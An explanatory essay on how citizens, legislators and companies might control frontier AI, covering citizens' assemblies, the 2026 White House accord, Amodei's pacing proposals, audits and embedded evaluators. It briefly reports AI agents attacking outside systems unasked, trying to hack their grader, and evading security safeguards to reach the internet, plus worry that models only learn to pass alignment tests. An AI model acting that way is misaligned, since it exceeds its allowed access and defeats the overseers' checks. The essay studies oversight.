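# Public deliberation on how AI can be controlled: methods, evidence and obstacles

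## What it means to control AI, and who decides at present

Public deliberation on AI control is an attempt to involve ordinary citizens, working with experts, in deciding which advanced AI systems companies may build, how fast, who inspects the work and who can stop it. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A handful of companies develop these models. In the United States, where several of the leading companies are based, a few executives and officials have so far set most of the limits.

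Ireland convened a citizens' panel before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and France began one on climate policy in 2019. AI is a harder subject for such panels because the models change within months and companies hold much of the evidence. People who argue about "controlling AI" also often mean different things by it.

### Three meanings of control

Technical control is the ability of a developer or user to direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to clear old newsletters out of an inbox, notice that it is deleting letters from the bank, and type "stop". The user has technical control if the assistant stops right away, and less of it if the assistant carries on or stops only after emptying the folder.

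Democratic control of AI is the ability of a public to set limits on AI and have them enforced through its institutions. Suppose a parliament forbids landlords to reject tenants on an AI score alone, and a rejected tenant can complain to an office that can issue fines. The law and the office that applies it would protect the tenant even if the scoring software worked exactly as its maker intended.

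AI sovereignty is a country's ability to choose, run and govern the AI it relies on without permission from another state or a foreign company. A Portuguese hospital that drafts its discharge letters with an American model depends on what the US government decides, whatever Portuguese voters think. For example, Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was still discussing with the US government whether it could lift export controls on the company's latest models.

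Any of these can exist without the others. A company may fully control its model without being accountable to anyone. A legislature may ban a behaviour that no engineer yet knows how to train out of a model. A government may run its own AI on its own soil and still exclude its citizens from every decision about it.

People mean different things by control of AI. An engineer might say AI is under control because her company can retrain its models or switch them off. A trade unionist might say it isn't, because nobody asked the staff before the software arrived. A minister might say it will be once the country has its own data centres. All three may be right, since each is talking about a different kind of control. When these meanings are confused, the remedy doesn't match the complaint, and people who objected to having no say are promised better shutdown tests.

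Real speeches contain the same ambiguity. In September 2026 the Democratic senator Andy Kim said that a safety bill could "help us maintain control", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). "Us" might mean people rather than machines, or Congress rather than the companies, and a listener could agree with one meaning and disagree with the other. A chair can usually clear up this confusion in a discussion by asking each speaker who would have control.

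### Polls, consultations and mini-publics

Methods of involving the public differ in who takes part and in what participants do before they answer. A proposed rule that came before the US Senate in September 2026 illustrates these differences. It would require developers to give a public body access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release.

An opinion poll puts the same questions to a sample of the population and counts the answers. It is quick, and a well-drawn sample gives a reasonably accurate picture of opinion at the time. But most respondents will never have considered how long a safety test takes, and many will still answer questions about it.

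In a consultation, anyone who wants to can comment. On the 45-day rule, developers, law firms and campaign groups would reply, often with details that officials lack. The balance of replies depends on who is organised and has time, so it does not show what the population thinks.

Deliberation means reaching a judgement by exchanging reasons and evidence, rather than by counting existing opinions. Juries deliberate, and parliamentary committees sometimes do. In a mini-public, organisers choose a small group of ordinary people by lot to resemble the population, and the group learns about an issue and discusses it. Organisers usually draw the lot within quotas for traits such as age and education, which is called stratified selection, because a simple lottery among people willing to come tends to select too many graduates and too few young people.

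Mini-publics come in two main forms. In a citizens' assembly, which Americans often call a civic assembly, members meet over several days and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, members answer the same questionnaire before and after briefing and discussion, and the result is the measured change in their opinions rather than a joint text. In either form, members weighing the 45-day rule could ask an evaluator what she can find in 45 days and ask a developer what it would lose by waiting, and they might then prefer a different number of days. A mini-public can advise, but it has only as much power as an institution agrees to give it.

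### Who decided in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked his own industry to adopt pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet.

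His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators, whom he called embedded evaluators, would have ongoing, employee-like access to each company. Second, companies in democratic countries would share common standards and limits. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. President Donald Trump had rejected such coordination with China by early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

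Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI replied the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Brewster reported in *'Dario is right'* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing it required little of them, but Anthropic went further and immediately committed to admitting embedded evaluators.

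Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and he listed time for public deliberation among the benefits of a slower pace. But in his outline of the plan, companies, evaluators and governments carry out the steps, and he does not say how citizens' deliberation would lead to a decision.

The appeal met resistance in Washington. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes Trump as leading the opposition. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, largely deferred to the White House, while Democrats arranged briefings and called for a stronger response. A bipartisan Senate group had recommended in 2024 that at least $32 billion be spent over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. "We never do anything until we have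 a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, on 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that the president had that day ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

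1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
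4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The scheme is a sensible approach to technical control, and it responds to real incidents, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. It does less for democratic control, because the findings go no further than the company's own board. The four layers include no duty to publish what the auditor finds, no right of inspection for a public body and no penalty. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A company could therefore break its promise to use an external auditor without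 breaking any law. The signatories did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The people involved read the document differently. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee ought to catch dismissed warnings like these, but whether they would depends on how far directors will go against their own management.

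Also on 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill regulating AI developers. Under the bill, according to Roll Call, an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

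Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, and this blocked the bill. Because there was no vote, the outcome is poor evidence of what a majority wanted. Opinion also did not divide neatly by party. Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued in a newspaper article that day for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment.

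Cruz said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws, and he spoke of a race with China. He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market flotations in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

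With Congress inactive, the executive branch makes AI policy through export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines, which Axios described as the building blocks of a "shadow AI policy". Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told Axios' *AI+ Government* earlier in 2026 that "regulating by contract" gives huge power to whichever agency negotiates the contract, because the contract's terms become the administration's policy in practice. Trump also signed an executive order in June that provides for a regulatory framework on AI. Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that the administration had not released the framework by 6 October, and that two Democratic senators were asking what influence the industry had had on it.

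### Whether companies should set their own pace

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks this settles very little. Amodei had cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn similar sums from the same funders would depend on the people they are checking, while those who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares this arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved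 the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way.

Part of Karpf's criticism does not apply to Amodei, who called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's step. Both agree that goodwill will not be enough across the industry. The argument about pay still holds, because a legal mandate does not by itself settle who employs the evaluators. Karpf's broader point, that the industry should not design its own regulator, applies more strongly to the accord than to the essay, because under the accord the companies themselves meet to write the standards.

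The administration's defence starts from a similar suspicion. Vice-President JD Vance called it "a little bit weird" that frontier companies were begging for regulation and compared their appeal to a Trojan horse, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not say what he thought they stood to gain. He wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and said that Congress and the White House should agree on any regime. By 29 September he was praising the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said it was "because they're outstanding people". Johnson pointed to the industry's own layers of internal and external review.

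Vance and Karpf both expect large companies to shape rules in their own favour. Karpf therefore wants government to write and enforce the rules, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission could already use its existing powers much more aggressively. Vance is instead wary of new rules. He has a point, because a licensing regime that only rich firms can afford would protect them from newcomers, while a voluntary pact would not. But if the companies' motives are suspect when they ask for oversight, it is hard to see why they would be reliable when overseeing themselves, and Trump's answer about outstanding people does not resolve this.

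### What a public would need in order to take part

If a hundred citizens drawn by lot had met in Washington in the first week of October 2026, they could have read the one-page accord but not the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models, which bears directly on who controls those models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that legislators and the public could not read the framework. Legislators need it to write guardrails into law, and the public needs it to oversee the government's own reviewing.

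They would also have needed facts about the models. Nobody can judge whether 45 days is long enough, or whether internal controls suffice, without knowing what went wrong in the summer's incidents and what the companies' checks missed. Companies hold most of that information, so a citizens' panel needs someone with the right to ask for it, and experts who can explain it and don't depend on the companies for their income. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators also applies to these experts.

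Timing is another obstacle. The accord came seventeen days after Amodei's call, but recruiting and running a citizens' assembly takes months. Organisers who wait for a crisis will be too late to influence an agreement signed that quickly. They can prepare a standing panel in advance or focus on a slower decision.

In October 2026, Congress could still make a slower decision. Trump and the executives had already signed their accord and had little reason to reopen it, but Cruz was still working on his bill with Thune and Klobuchar, and he had told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". In keeping with that statement, a committee could have promised in advance to answer the citizens' recommendations in writing, point by point. Without such a promise from someone in office, the hundred citizens' recommendations would have carried no more weight than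 another letter to Washington.

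## Choosing questions that citizens can answer

Even if a Senate committee had promised in October 2026 to answer a hundred citizens point by point, someone would have had to decide what to ask them. The question "How should AI be controlled?" involves engineering, forecasting, ethics and constitutional law, and nobody is competent in all four. Long before AI, people were arguing about which public questions ordinary citizens can handle.

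### Experts and self-government

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the sceptical case in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that most people know public affairs only through simplified pictures in their heads, because the world is too large and they are too busy to examine it. He wanted independent bureaus of experts to collect the facts and pass them to officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he limited citizens to little more than watching from outside and backing whichever side in a dispute followed workable rules.

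The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. He thought experts who lost touch with the public would become a class with its own interests, so he wanted to improve public discussion instead.

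Dewey's argument works well for AI that people already live with. A tenant rejected by a scoring program can tell its developer things that no laboratory test would reveal. The argument works less well for the largest risks of frontier AI, because nobody can yet describe a catastrophic loss of control from experience.

Nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty, and the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl returned to it over three decades. Arms Control Wonk (2016) recounts that in 1953 he wrote that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy, in a volume whose contributors worried about secrecy and the shortage of time. He gave his answer in the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and in a lecture drawn from it, *Las armas nucleares* (1985).

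Guardianship is the idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl, who traces the idea to Plato, tested it on nuclear weapons because hardly any other policy gives it better support. He described a choice between two strategies. One has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly every American dies. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. An analyst can try to estimate the probabilities, but her training doesn't equip her to decide which gamble to take. Dahl concluded that such a choice can have no expert answer.

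Dahl also thought that technical judgements were less technical than they looked. For example, American planners had decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics used common sense about how rivals behave to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

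Dahl accepted delegating decisions to officials because citizens can take that authority back. Under guardianship, they could recover it only by revolution.

Dahl admits that a people can make mistakes, but replies that undemocratic leaders committed the worst blunders of the twentieth century. That doesn't prove that citizens choose well, and it does little to settle whether a hundred Americans could assess a model's safety tests. His argument supports a narrower conclusion, that technical knowledge gives nobody the right to settle a trade-off between values for everyone else. In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, applies the same division of labour to AI. It argues that experts can say what is possible, but public deliberation is needed to say what is desirable. Dahl also proposed a "mini-populus"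 of randomly chosen citizens to complement elected representatives on complex issues. According to *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, he did so partly because he was concerned about the influence of experts.

### When a varied group reasons better

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further than Dahl, arguing that a group of ordinary citizens can find better answers than a group of the ablest individuals. Her argument in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013) starts from Lu Hong and Scott Page's "Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem". The theorem concerns cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem and search for solutions. These need not match differences in sex, ethnicity or opinion.

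A randomly selected group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers when four conditions hold. The problem must be hard, and every member must be reasonably capable. The group must have more than a handful of members and come from a large pool. Members must also get stuck in different places, so that the best solution is the only one on which they would all get stuck.

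The last condition matters most. A discussion stops when no member can improve on the current proposal, so if the best solution is the only one where all the members would get stuck, the discussion cannot stop anywhere else. The most able individuals often think alike, so they get stuck on the same proposals. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026) describes a similar weakness among health experts, who know more than the public but tend to be alike in education and social class, and may therefore share blind spots.

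Landemore's main example is a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where people kept getting mugged. The city first posted a police car nearby, which deterred muggers only while it was there. At a later meeting, somebody suggested lights. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lighting complicated, and someone else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, but another participant thought of federal stimulus funds. The city installed three lamps for $40,000, and as of November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

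Everyone in that discussion wanted a safer bridge and could see that lamps were a better idea than a parked police car. Landemore acknowledges that her argument depends on both this kind of shared goal and an "oracle", an easy and accurate way to tell how good a proposal is once someone has made it.

Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, objects to assuming an oracle because it makes political problems look simpler than they are. His own model has no oracle and relies instead on diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each further person who thinks in the same way adds less than the last. Drawing citizens by lot still secures the benefits of diversity better than elections or rule by the knowledgeable. But Benson concludes that diversity alone is not enough to show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative.

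*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) is harsher and calls Landemore's argument "invalid and unsound". The theorem's conditions do nearly contain its conclusion, but this matters less for a problem like the bridge, where the conditions seem to have roughly held. Landemore has since moved towards a mixed position. *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (Landemore and Sakai, 2024) reviews the models developed from Hong and Page's and finds that they generally support including citizens, but also support bringing experts back in certain contexts.

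Her suggestion that larger groups will tend to be smarter is also open to doubt. Berger, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation*, simulated groups whose members exchange evidence for and against a proposition. In one version, everybody talked together throughout. In the other, members talked first in small cells, and then a representative of each cell brought some of its strongest evidence to a discussion among the representatives, which lasted for the remaining rounds. The two-stage version often matched or beat the full group, because it filtered out weak evidence and broke up entrenched beliefs. The simulated members had no interests of their own and all agreed on which way each piece of evidence pointed, so the result has little bearing on conflicts of value.

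Landemore's argument is strongest for AI questions where people share an aim and can soon see what works. If a city wants residents to be able to contest decisions made by its benefits software, a group of claimants, caseworkers and programmers will probably design a better appeals procedure than programmers alone, and the city can check within months whether people use it. Benson's objection is much stronger against an assembly on how fast to develop AI. Nobody can check whether a proposed slowdown would prevent a catastrophe, and members who weigh medical progress against safety differently don't share a goal. Citizens should still take part in that decision, but for Dahl's reason rather than Landemore's.

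Landemore also prefers a plain lottery partly because a parliament cannot foresee the problems it will face. If it could, she writes, it would do better to include extra people with relevant and unusual perspectives. An assembly on one announced AI question knows its problem in advance, so her reasoning would allow its organisers to depart from a plain lottery.

### Four tasks for an assembly

An assembly on AI could state what society values and how much risk it will accept. It could diagnose a technical incident, choose the response to an emergency, or review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is best suited to stating values and reviewing conduct.

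Stating values requires judgement about common purposes, and members can take several weekends over it with little harm. In the French climate convention, for example, the government had set a target for cutting emissions, and members worked out measures to reach it and argued about who could fairly bear the burden. An AI assembly could likewise decide which harms it would accept almost no risk of, and which it would tolerate for the sake of better medicine.

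Questions that involve values are not always easy to recognize. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a possible rule, which is to treat public controversy as a sign of ethical complexity. Under this rule, public engagement should help with gene editing, which is controversial, while specialists can handle the Apgar score, an undisputed measure that clinicians use to assess newborn babies. The rule could mislead on AI, where an issue may attract no controversy because it is secret. In early October 2026, for example, the public could hardly argue about the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models, because it had not been released.

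Diagnosing an incident is a poor use of an assembly. After the swarm attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, investigators needed to find out quickly how it had happened, which takes people who can read system logs. Giving a hundred members the details of an unrepaired weakness could also help the next attacker. Members could still understand the findings once specialists had explained them.

It is harder to judge whether emergency decisions suit public deliberation. Officials may have only hours to decide, while an assembly takes months, yet the decision may involve large sacrifices. Gresham College (2024) points out that in an emergency as long and complex as COVID-19, it becomes unclear whose expertise counts. For example, deciding how long schools stay closed could call for a doctor's expertise or a teacher's. The public can still give some advice in the slower phases, and officials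 usually have more time to seek it when ending restrictions than when imposing them. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* describes how 30,000 Dutch citizens advised their government on relaxing its lockdown.

A citizens' assembly can meet in calm conditions, before an AI emergency, and recommend what officials may do in its first hours. Officials can then act quickly within those limits. Members might recommend, for instance, that a minister may order a developer to suspend a model for up to 72 hours if the model is attacking outside systems, that hospitals keep access to models that patients depend on, and that only a parliamentary vote can extend the order. Parliament would have to put these recommendations into law. The 72-hour limit and the vote would keep the minister's authority delegated, in Dahl's sense, because parliament could let it lapse.

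The weakness of this proposal is that the next emergency may be very different from the one members had in mind. If they list permitted actions too narrowly, officials will have to break the rules or do nothing, and if they write "all necessary measures", they set no limit. Limits on duration, duties to report and a guaranteed review work better in unforeseen emergencies than a list of scenarios. Organisers can test a draft by applying it to past incidents and checking which actions it would have allowed.

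Afterwards, a second assembly can use the same bounds to judge whether the minister had evidence of an attack, ended the order on time and reported honestly to parliament. Specialists would first need to reconstruct the technical events, and the law would have to require officials and companies to keep their records. The second assembly should have newly drawn members, so that nobody defends rules they wrote.

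### Splitting "Should AI development be slowed?"

Popular demand for AI regulation surged in 2026, but *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that it is still unclear what sort of regulation people want and from whom, and that polls give only broad indications. The question "Should AI development be slowed?" is also too broad, because two people may both answer yes when one wants a 45-day wait before releases and the other wants to halt the training of new models. A more useful brief would name frontier AI and then separate four kinds of question.

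| Kind | Example | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How fast have frontier models improved in the past year, and what did companies' checks miss in the summer's incidents? | Specialists with access to company records |
| Forecast | How likely is a serious loss of control within a year, and how far would a slower pace reduce that chance? | Several specialists who disagree, each giving a range |
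| Value | How long a delay in useful AI is a given reduction in risk worth, and who should bear the cost? | Citizens |
| Authority | Who may order a slowdown, under what law and for how long? | Elected bodies, subject to the courts |

People easily mistake forecasts for facts. Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet was a forecast, however much he knew about the models. Dahl cites a review of many fields that found expertise added little to the accuracy of predictions, so an assembly shouldn't rely on one distinguished witness. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that experts can capture the process unless citizens can hear competing experts.

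The forecast also contains a value judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as "serious", such as whether a day without card payments qualifies or only deaths do. Citizens should settle this before the specialists start estimating, and then meet again to weigh the estimates. Since the specialists will disagree, citizens should be asked what they would accept at different levels of risk. Would they accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100? Would they still accept it if the cut was from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000?

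The wording of a question can change how people answer it. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people preferred to save 200 for certain. When the researchers reworded the options in a logically equivalent way, most people preferred the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. An assembly could therefore seem to favour or oppose a slowdown because of how the options were worded. Organisers can present the choice both ways, as lives saved and as lives lost, and let members discuss any change in their answers.

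A close vote is also weak evidence of what the wider public would decide. Eyal (2026), in *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, argues that mini-publics on health policy are too small to give reliable estimates of what a population wants. The same applies to AI. Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 is too close to show which side a national majority would take after the same discussion. The members' reasons, and the conditions they attach, are more informative than a narrow count.

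Elected bodies should hold authority because voters can remove them, and it is disputed whether a mini-public may bind people who took no part in it. But elections can also exclude people affected by a decision. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no state can govern nuclear weapons democratically by itself, since the people abroad who would be affected have no say. A US government decision on the pace of frontier AI would also affect people who cannot vote in the US.

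### How questions fail

Questions that are too broad produce answers that nobody could oppose. An assembly's members could say that AI should be safe, fair and transparent before they had deliberated at all. If small groups spend their sessions arguing about what the question means, it may be too broad. German organisers avoided this problem in 1987, when citizen panels called planning cells considered a new digital telephone standard. Berger and colleagues recount that the panels dealt with specific policy questions, such as how billing should work. An organiser can test a draft question by writing two opposite answers to it and asking the responsible official what she would do differently in each case. If she would do the same thing in both, the question needs more work.

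Sometimes citizens are asked about a decision that has already been made. In October 2026 it would have been late to ask them whether the six signatories of the White House accord should accept outside auditors, since the companies had just agreed to do so. It was still an open question whether Congress should force the companies to publish the auditors' findings. The clearest sign of this mistake is that the sponsor cannot name a decision due after the assembly reports. Another is an official response made up mostly of policies that were under way before the members met.

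The third fault is to leave out options members would want to consider. DemNext observes that when AI laboratories consult the public, the laboratories set the agenda and often exclude key questions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons finds that most proposals for making AI accountable leave out the question of whether a field such as child protection should use AI at all. A panel that has to choose between two scoring systems for families cannot say that it wants neither. Signs of this fault are that members keep asking for an option that is missing from the sheet, or that many abstain. Outside critics may also challenge the scope, as happened in Snohomish County in Washington State. Before the first session, organisers can show the draft to the people most likely to reject the result, ask each of them to add the option they would vote for, and publish a reason for every option they refuse.

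## Finding out which limits on frontier AI could be enforced

Even when an assembly has every serious option in front of it, members need to know which ones anybody could carry out. A two-week wait inside one company and a worldwide ban on large training runs need very different things to work, though they look similar on paper. Whether a limit would hold is mostly a question of fact, so specialists should answer it.

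They can put five questions to any proposed limit:

1. What does it restrict?
2. Who holds the lever, meaning the power to impose the limit and to lift it?
3. How would anyone see a breach?
4. What happens after a breach?
5. What would defeat the limit even if its enforcers did their jobs?

A fishing quota limits how much cod a boat may land. A ministry sets it, inspectors weigh the catch in port, and a skipper who cheats can lose his licence. Boats can evade the quota by landing their fish in another country. If nobody weighed the catch, compliance would be largely voluntary, and roughly the same is true of several proposals for AI.

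### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic has done

Many of the proposals under discussion at the end of 2026 appear in Amodei's two essays on pacing. In September he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, shared limits and international coordination. He did not insist on that order, and he warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

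Amodei also explained why he wanted a slower pace now but had seen little sense in one in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

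On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes most of the details. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
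2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** These would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
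5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

Anthropic's own steps are narrower. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over a hundred more are following.

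Delaying pretraining can make a company lose significant ground, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The waiting period sets it back much less. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law, so his own company's waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone. The newspaper attributes the gap to investor pressure. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't, which is a reason to want a law, but it also means that voluntary limits will usually be weaker than the companies setting them think necessary.

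### Risk assessments and audits before release

An audit before release restricts the sale of a model until someone has tested it. This is the most familiar kind of limit, because governments already require something similar for medicines and aircraft. Warner's Senate bill, with its 45-day rule, proposes this kind of limit.

The bill's main gap is that frontier models can do harm before anyone sells them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The 45 days would have come too late for such a model, although the bill's duty to report incidents might have covered it. Amodei's first two principles would close the gap, because they also cover models that a company is still training or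 uses only in-house. Such models can misbehave too, and thieves can steal them.

The proposal would also shift control from the company to the state. In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Parekh observes that the November version comes close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secret. An assembly could usefully examine that process, since the agency could abuse this power.

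After a breach, the agency could block the model, and courts could also act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". On this view, a company that passed its audit and then caused harm through carelessness would still have to pay damages. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which improves the chances of a bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

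An audit can also fail because the auditors do not know how to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also do not usually make the kind of standard, structured claim about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute.

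This problem is less severe for some other risks. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer by giving it one to attack. They can also check whether a company followed its own procedures, kept its records and fixed the faults it found. Audits can therefore enforce a good deal of discipline today, but nobody can measure whether a model will remain under control well enough to certify it.

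### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators make breaches visible but do not themselves restrict anything. Most limits on what happens inside a company need them or people in a similar role.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began receiving employee-like access in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

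The arrangement soon produced a result. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding was uncomfortable for a company that warns about self-improving AI, and its publication counts in favour of the scheme. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

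*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had answered no in September, before the access began. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last objection is the most serious. More money and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could address the other two, but an evaluator has no power over a company that can dismiss her, however good her access is. Amodei's third principle would put the access into law.

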